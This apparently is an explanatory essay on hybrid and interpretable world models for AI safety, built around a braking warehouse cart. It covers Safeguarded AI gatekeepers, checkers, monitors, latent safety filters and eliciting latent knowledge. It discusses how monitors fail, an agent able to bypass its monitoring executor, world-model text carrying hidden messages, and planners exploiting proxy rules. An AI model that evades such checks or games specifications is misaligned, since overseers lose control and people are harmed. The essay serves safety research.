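In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that built-in knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that in practice people attached to human knowledge have tended to dismiss learning. Javed, his former student, adds that a simulator built by people improves only when people notice a mistake, whereas an agent that learns its own model can keep correcting that model.

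The argument is strongest against fully symbolic models. The game-playing model of Andreoni and colleagues, for example, has no variable for a hazard that nobody listed. A hybrid model can learn about that hazard through its opaque features, so an incomplete list of concepts needn't limit its predictions. But if Sutton's pattern holds, the opaque features will contribute more to the predictions as computing power grows, and the readable variables could remain accurate while affecting the predictions less. There is little evidence on this. In the language model Steerling, concepts contributed more as training used more computing power, but that measure also counted concepts without names.

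Sutton also judges built-in knowledge by whether it makes systems more capable. A readable speed variable can be useful even if it doesn't improve the cart's driving, because it lets someone see when the cart is going too fast.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, accepts Sutton's point about fixed concepts but still wants models that people can audit. The document sets out a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple proposes that people supply a *meta-ontology*, a general language for describing models, instead of an *ontology*, a fixed list of the kinds of things that exist. Differential equations are one such language. They require every variable to have a rate of change, but the variable can be blood glucose or the voltage of a nerve cell. Experts, helped by AI assistants, would write the models, and teams of people would audit them. Ammann's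 2026 version of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, keeps this idea, although other parts of the programme have changed.

Experts can add to the list of concepts whenever they find a gap, which is a good answer to the charge that any such list will be too short. But this doesn't make every variable readable. Dalrymple wants the language to include neural networks, which are mathematically functions. The hybrid equation dz/dt = g(z, u) is a valid differential equation, and someone can understand its form without knowing what z represents. Auditors would still have to find out what each network contributes.

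Dalrymple also makes the task easier by proposing that early applications be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly understand the system and can measure it well enough. Balancing an electricity grid is one candidate, since much of the difficulty comes from the number of components. Missing concepts are a more serious problem where nobody yet knows which variables matter, because auditors then have little to compare a model with.

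Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, argues that the preference for learning a whole world model from scratch is partly fashion. Engineers who build industrial robots never stopped writing parts of their models by hand. Holtman considers it almost routine to combine handwritten and learned parts in a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. For each quantity, programmers can either write the function that computes it or train a network to do so.

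In Holtman's graphs, a single node can stand for a large part of the world, with the details inside a learned function, so programmers don't need to list every object a robot will meet. They control how the nodes connect and could, for instance, change how the reward depends on the state of the world without decoding the network that predicts that state. The neurosymbolic world model of Tamassia and colleagues allows a similar edit, but only because its reward rule uses variables whose meaning people can check. Seeing where a network's output goes in a causal graph can be enough to block some kinds of influence, but it doesn't reveal what the network has learned.

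A system that keeps learning can stop using the concepts people gave it. If programmers supply a model of human behaviour and the AI later learns a better one, it might predict people with the learned model and ignore the supplied one, along with any safety rule that refers to it. It might also apply the supplied model to things that aren't human, such as teddy bears.

### Would a readable world model be enough?

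Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, argues that if people could fully understand and edit an advanced AI's world model, they could make the AI safe even if its goals and plans stayed opaque. They could find the concept they want the AI to care about and train the AI to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new decision-maker on it or write a search procedure for it by hand. The last two options don't rely on the original AI's goals.

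The argument assumes that people can recognize the AI's concepts. Ruthenis bases this on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the most efficient ways to divide up the world depend largely on the world itself, so different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, a tree is a useful unit for almost anyone predicting what happens in a forest. Ruthenis also expects the AI's world model to have a consistent format, because many parts of an advanced AI would have to read it.

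The essay includes evidence that current language models lack unified world models. Researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It did so when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suggests that unified world models may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers have not yet found them in current ones.

In the comments, readers also objected that a world model may divide up the same situation in several ways and so contain several rough matches for one human concept, each influencing the AI's decisions differently. Depending on how training went, it may also lack the concept altogether. Another reader was confident about finding chairs in a world model but much less confident about finding human values. These objections matter for hybrid models too, because labels can tie one variable to "person" but do not stop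 the opaque features from holding a second, slightly different version of that concept.

The comments also discuss an AI that writes its world model in ordinary language, equations and code. Ruthenis expected this to be wasteful, because each query would require a language model to read and write a lot of text. The wording could also drift from ordinary usage or carry hidden messages. The result might be terabytes of text that nobody could sort through, and forcing it to look more readable would make it less practical.

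Ruthenis is more optimistic about a different approach in the later *Research Agenda* (2025), which proposes compressing a large body of data into a symbolic model rather than making an AI think in readable symbols. The compression process may use any method, but it must look for the model that is shortest when written in a language people know, such as Python. This rule would disfavor neural networks, because every parameter would add to the length. Ruthenis expects short models to build complex ideas in small steps from simpler ones, so people could learn them much as they learn a large codebase or a new area of physics.

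Ruthenis claims in the agenda that making a model readable would add only a "flat" amount to its length. The claim relies on a standard result about programming languages, that anyone can translate a program from one general-purpose language to another by attaching an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on the program. An interpreter of a million characters would add 0.1% to a model of a billion characters. But the result limits only the program's length, not how long it takes to run or how long people need to understand it. Short programs can be very hard to read, and Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind. The agenda is also at an early stage, with little work yet on one of its three main problems, how to sort raw data into sets from which a program can learn abstractions.

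A hybrid model doesn't meet the conditions of either proposal, because part of it stays opaque. People could still use its readable variables to state a goal, as with the grid coordinates of Tamassia and colleagues, but predicting which actions will reach that goal may depend on the opaque part.

### How much a decision rests on the opaque part

Adding opaque features is therefore a practical answer to Sutton's objection, but the model can then be right for reasons people cannot see. This matters more for some decisions than for others, and a single score for the whole model can hide the difference.

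For the cart to stop within 3 m from a speed v, its braking a(z) must exceed v²/6:

| Speed | Braking needed to stop within 3 m | Dry floor, 4 m/s² | Wet floor, 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.17 m/s² | Stops | Stops |
| 4 m/s | 2.67 m/s² | Stops | Hits the obstacle |

At 1 m/s, the answer is the same on both floors. If engineers have confirmed by testing that the brakes always provide at least 0.5 m/s² of deceleration, a supervisor can approve the plan from speed and distance alone, even if z is wrong. At 4 m/s, approval also depends on z being right.

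## Approving and monitoring an AI's actions through the interpretable variables

An AI system may propose actions much faster than people can review them, so overseers need an automatic check. They write a *specification*, a precise statement of which predicted outcomes are acceptable, such as "the cart's position never exceeds 3 m". When the planner proposes an action, the world model predicts a rollout, and a program called a *checker* compares every predicted state with the specification. If the rollout passes, the system acts. A *monitor* then compares the predictions with the sensor readings as they arrive. If they don't match, the monitor stops the plan or hands control to a backup.

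Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s on a wet floor, 3 m from an obstacle, but z still has its dry-floor value. The model predicts that the cart will stop after 2 m, so the checker approves the plan. After a quarter of a second of braking, the predicted speed is 3 m/s, but the speedometer shows 3.5 m/s. The monitor detects the error too late, because the cart has already travelled 0.94 m and needs another 3.5²/4 ≈ 3.06 m to stop, with only 2.06 m left.

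A monitor prevents harm only if the system can still recover when the alarm goes off. If the cart had tested its brakes for a quarter of a second when it was 5 m away, the monitor would have found the same mismatch with 4.06 m left, which is enough room to recover.

### Checkers and monitors in use

The checker in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) stores the state of the world as a set of facts. For each action in a plan, it confirms that the action is possible, applies the action's effects to a copy of the state, and infers what else must then be true. It rejects the plan if anything in the new state belongs to a category that people have defined as unsafe.

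*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, cites work by Ravichandran and colleagues in which such checks cut unsafe plan execution from over 92% to below 3%, even under the worst attempts to trick the system. Checkers differ in how much assurance they give. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists some that prove a plan meets its specification and others that use a language model to review the plan without formal proof.

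*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a working monitor. An AI agent writes a program that models a game, then plans with it. After each move, a plan executor compares the predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. The researchers instructed the agent to use the executor as early as possible, but the agent could bypass it because it also had direct access to the game. On a real machine, every command from the planner to the motors would have to pass through the monitor.

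### A limit on the opaque part

The checker in the cart example failed because its answer depended on z. With a tested limit on the braking, like the one that let a supervisor approve the plan at 1 m/s, the answer no longer depends on z. The limit also shows how fast the cart may go.

Write the cart's braking as the nominal 4 m/s² minus a learned correction h(z):

a = 4 − h(z)

Suppose people can trust that the correction never lowers the braking by more than 2 m/s². The worst case is then a = 2 m/s², whatever the value of z. To stop within 3 m, the cart needs

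v²/(2 × 2) ≤ 3, so v ≤ √12 ≈ 3.46 m/s

The checker can approve any full stop from 3.46 m/s or less without reading z. It would reject the stop from 4 m/s.

| Most the correction can lower the braking | Worst-case braking | Highest safe speed, 3 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4.90 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 4.24 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3.46 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2.45 m/s |
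| 4 m/s² | 0 m/s² | None |

Without a bound on the correction, a person could understand the readable equation and still not know whether the cart will stop. A correction of 4 m/s² would mean that the brakes have no effect, and a larger one would mean that the cart speeds up while braking, but the equation would be the same in every case.

An engineer can easily build a network whose output always stays between 0 and 2, but this limits only the model's predictions. On ice, the cart might brake at 1 m/s² while the model still predicts at least 2 m/s², so the checker would approve a stop from 3.4 m/s that actually takes 5.8 m. The bound has to hold for the actual floors and brakes. Engineers could support it by testing the cart on the slipperiest floor it will meet and keeping it off untested floors.

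The bound also has to cover every way the opaque features can affect the checked variables. If the model computes the next speed partly from an opaque copy of the current speed, a limit on h(z) does not bound errors in that copy.

The worst-case limit of 3.46 m/s also makes the cart 29% slower than it needs to be on a dry floor, where it could safely do 4.90 m/s. The checker could allow more speed whenever z indicates a dry floor, but approval would then depend on z again.

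The same bound can protect the cart throughout a journey. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA describes a design in which a verifier must confirm before every action that a simple backup controller could bring the system to safety afterwards. If the confirmation fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. Suppose the cart decides what to do every quarter of a second and its backup is to brake fully. At 4 m/s, it covers 1 m before the next decision and may then need 4 m to stop. The verifier therefore lets it keep its speed only if it is at least 5 m from the obstacle. Every approved action leaves the cart where the backup can still stop it in time, so the guarantee carries over from each step to the next.

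### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a general version of this approach. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI that proposes the actions can remain opaque.

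They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions change after deployment. For example, drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. They also expect that a readable world model will often be easier to build than a readable decision-maker. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

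The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if people built them successfully:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
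| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Different parts of a hybrid model can be at different levels. In the model of COVID-19 patients, the pharmacologists' equations could reach level 3 after a full audit, but the neural equation is at level 1. The Concept Bottleneck World Model is at level 1 throughout because a network computes all its dynamics. Its labels make some of the state readable, but they don't give experts a rule to audit. The cart's stopping guarantee could reach level 3 because it depends only on the equation and the bound, so it would hold for any network that respects the bound.

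Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar treatment for things that are hard to model, such as human behaviour. They accept that it may be impossible for a model of people to be both readable and highly accurate. They propose that the world model list a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against all of them. A cart near a pedestrian would then need a plan that works whether the pedestrian stops, walks on or turns back. As with the braking, a wider range of possibilities makes the guarantee more reliable and the permitted actions more cautious.

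Specifications also have levels, and one of the middle levels uses written logic but relies on neural networks to determine what its terms refer to. "Never drive towards a person" is such a specification if a neural network identifies what counts as a person. Most specifications over concepts learned from images would be of this kind, so their guarantees would depend on the network even if the logic were flawless.

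A safety proof is only as reliable as the world model it uses. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 98% for 20 steps and 37% for 1,000. To reduce this risk, they suggest approving actions for short periods and monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong.

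A possible objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to support such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI can only be very dangerous if it can plan reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But people may be unable to read an accurate model that an AI has learned.

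### What happened to ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build such a system, which it called a "gatekeeper". Under the 2024 plan, AI systems would search for proofs based on the human-audited models, and a small, trusted program would check the proofs. Dalrymple insisted on human auditing because the models define what could happen in the world, so an error in one would invalidate every proof that relied on it.

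The thesis gives an example of a specification. It limits the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing:

P(harmed with the AI acting, and unharmed if it does nothing) < 1/10,000

For the cart, this would count people it hits who would have been safe if it had stayed parked. Checking the rule requires a model that can predict both versions of events, along with a definition of "harmed" in terms of the model's variables.

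Before anyone had demonstrated the full gatekeeper, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025). Recent general-purpose models had all been more capable than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had also come to think that ARIA probably wouldn't have found a suitable team.

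According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the programme changed direction for two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tooling, meaning software that AI agents can use to write, store and check formal models and proofs. Timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

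Its first applications are in cybersecurity. The thesis cites AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks, and earlier evidence that formal proofs can help. In a US defence programme, formally verified software, including software on a helicopter that carries people, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Writing proofs for large systems used to take too much human effort, but AI could reduce that effort. ARIA's programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. ARIA cancelled a planned call for further work on physical systems, though existing projects continue.

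These changes mean that the programme will produce less evidence about models of the physical world, where hybrid models are most useful, but they don't show that the gatekeeper idea fails. Software is an easier case because its rules are already written down, while facts about the physical world, such as how well each warehouse floor grips a wheel, often aren't. The new thesis still makes people responsible for auditing specifications and assumptions, and treats this as more important when AI writes the proofs. Participants in the studies of people correcting concepts missed most of the errors, which suggests that such audits will need good tools.

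### Learning safety limits in opaque features

Some failures are hard to describe in chosen variables. To write an exact rule against spilling sweets from an open bag, an engineer would need variables for the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and equations for how they move, even though a person can tell from a picture whether the sweets have spilled.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn the limits directly in a world model's opaque features. People label images as safe or failed, and a network ℓ(z) learns to give negative values for failures. A second network, V(z), learns which states make failure unavoidable. In simplified form, its rule is

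V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxᵤ V(f(z, u)) }

where f predicts the next features after action u. V is negative if a failure has already happened, or if every available action leads to a state where V is negative. A cart 3 m from an obstacle at 4 m/s on a wet floor has not crashed, so ℓ is positive, but V is negative because even full braking won't save it. The *latent safety filter* lets the robot act normally while V stays above a threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that keeps V highest.

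The first test was a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter used camera images and the car's heading. Its F1 score for separating safe states from those where a crash was unavoidable was 0.984, compared with 0.987 for a similar method that received the car's true position. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240 cases and the other method in 246. When the researchers trained the world model without any right turns, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right.

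In the second test, a simulated arm had to pick up a green block between two red ones without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. SQRL is an earlier method that estimates the risk of each action.

| 50 attempts | Picked up the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
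| SQRL, lenient setting | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, strict setting | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, V turned negative halfway through, when the red blocks began to tip. The failure classifier reacted only at the end, after the blocks had fallen.

In the final test, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data included 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spilling it. The researchers applied the filter to a controller that had learned a bad grip. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills from 11 of 15 to 4, and three of those four involved a single sweet. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

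The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the model recognized the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move. They state that their implementation has no formal guarantee because the world model, the failure classifier and V can all contain errors. The filter can only prevent failures that the world model can predict, so somebody has to collect examples of failures first.

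People cannot tell from V why the filter allowed an action, but they can check the failure classifier against pictures. The classifier's output, "the sweets have spilled", is in effect an interpretable variable. A hybrid system could use written limits for speed and distance and a learned filter for spills.

The original method required training V again for each new safety rule. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a filter that accepts an image of the situation to avoid, so people can change the rule while the robot is running.

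Missing information is a more basic problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter can only distinguish two states if the encoder preserves the difference between them. A cart that has not braked yet may have the same features on wet and dry floors, so its filter must make the same decision for both, either stopping some carts unnecessarily or letting some crash.

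Another weakness of a basic filter is that it relies on a single prediction, which *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes is unreliable when the dynamics are uncertain. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the predicted features with those the encoder infers from the next observation. The filter uses recent errors to estimate a range of possible features, then uses the lowest safety value in that range. This resembles the worst-case calculation for the cart, but the range can widen only after the model has started making mistakes, whereas a tested limit on braking applies from the first stop.

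### Whether the readable variables are true

A specification over interpretable variables protects people only if those variables are right, however accurate the model's dynamics are. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes models whose update rule is a program that exactly reproduces the declared rules of a symbolic environment. Their rollouts add no error, so any remaining error comes from the specification or perception.

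Variables can be wrong because of faulty sensors. The problem is harder when the model has information that people lack. Suppose the warehouse cart has a variable for "the aisle is clear", which people label by watching its camera footage. Someone is standing behind a shelf. The cart's microphone has picked up footsteps, and z records a hidden person because this helps predict what the camera will show next. The labellers see an empty aisle and write "clear".

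The encoder could learn to output whether the aisle is clear, or whether it would look clear to someone watching the footage. These differ only when the labellers are wrong, and in those cases training on their labels favours the second meaning. If the encoder learns the second meaning, the checker would approve driving past the shelf at full speed even when the model's opaque features indicate that a person is behind it. A monitor that uses the same camera would detect nothing unexpected until the person stepped out.

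Researchers call this the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains two terms that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. An encoder can become a human simulator by fitting its labels, without any goal of deceiving people.

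Better feedback is one answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem using causal diagrams and shows that correct feedback during training can sometimes give an AI an incentive to answer honestly. In the warehouse, developers could hide colleagues behind shelves and label those aisles "occupied", which would penalize the human simulator. But developers can only stage situations they have thought of, so an encoder might learn to report people behind shelves and still copy the labellers' mistakes everywhere else.

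*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it which quality applies, so that developers can later request the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model generalizes correctly to better oversight than it received in training.

Another approach avoids depending on the AI's knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule such as "never give advice you believe is harmful" would require a reliable way to extract an AI's beliefs, which is hard with a black box. In their approach, people instead audit a separate world model. The audit covers how the world changes, but the system still has to work out the current state, often through a neural encoder.

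When sensors cannot settle the question, the checker can assume the worst case. If a person could step out from a shelf 1 m ahead, and the cart can brake at 2 m/s² or more, it must go no faster than √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 m/s to stop in time. This works without knowing what z contains, but the cart slows down at every shelf, even when nobody is there.

### Harm that no variable describes

Even accurate variables can leave out something important. Suppose a warehouse cart is carrying glass, but its specification covers only position and speed. The cart could stop well short of every obstacle and still break the glass each time. The checker would approve each stop, and the monitor would detect no deviation from the predictions.

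*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that a planner can find no violations in its model and still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has never encountered the forklifts that use that route. Gathering more data may not help, because rare and dangerous failures may never appear in a fixed training set, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns.

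Planning makes such gaps more dangerous. A planner that compares thousands of actions will tend to choose those whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. It can also exploit a specification that forbids only a convenient proxy for harm. For example, a rule that the cart must never touch a person would still allow it to push a crate into someone.

People can add the missing variable, but they may discover that they need it only after the first accident. They can also write cautious rules that don't require a full list of harms, such as a rule that keeps the robot in places and conditions where people have tested it. Delgrange proposes that a verifier measure how well the model matches the world in each region and mark rarely visited routes as uncertified. The forklift shortcut would then be off limits even though nobody had thought of forklifts. This proposal is a research agenda,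 and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error tend to be overcautious and to become outdated as the robot changes its behaviour.

Opaque features can help here because they may respond to things that nobody named. *When World Models Lie* mentions an existing filter, UNISafe, that treats unfamiliar features as unsafe, and its own method becomes more cautious when the features are hard to predict. Either method could react to a strange floor or an unknown machine even if nobody had listed it.

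But such alarms detect only what is unfamiliar or badly predicted, so they can miss harm that is familiar and well predicted. If the cart has always braked hard with glass on board, hard braking is normal in its data. The box is sealed, so broken glass doesn't change the images or make them harder to predict. Somebody has to open the boxes, find the damage and add a limit on how sharply the cart may brake. With a limit of 1.5 m/s², the highest speed from which the cart can stop within 3 m falls from 3.46 to 3 m/s.
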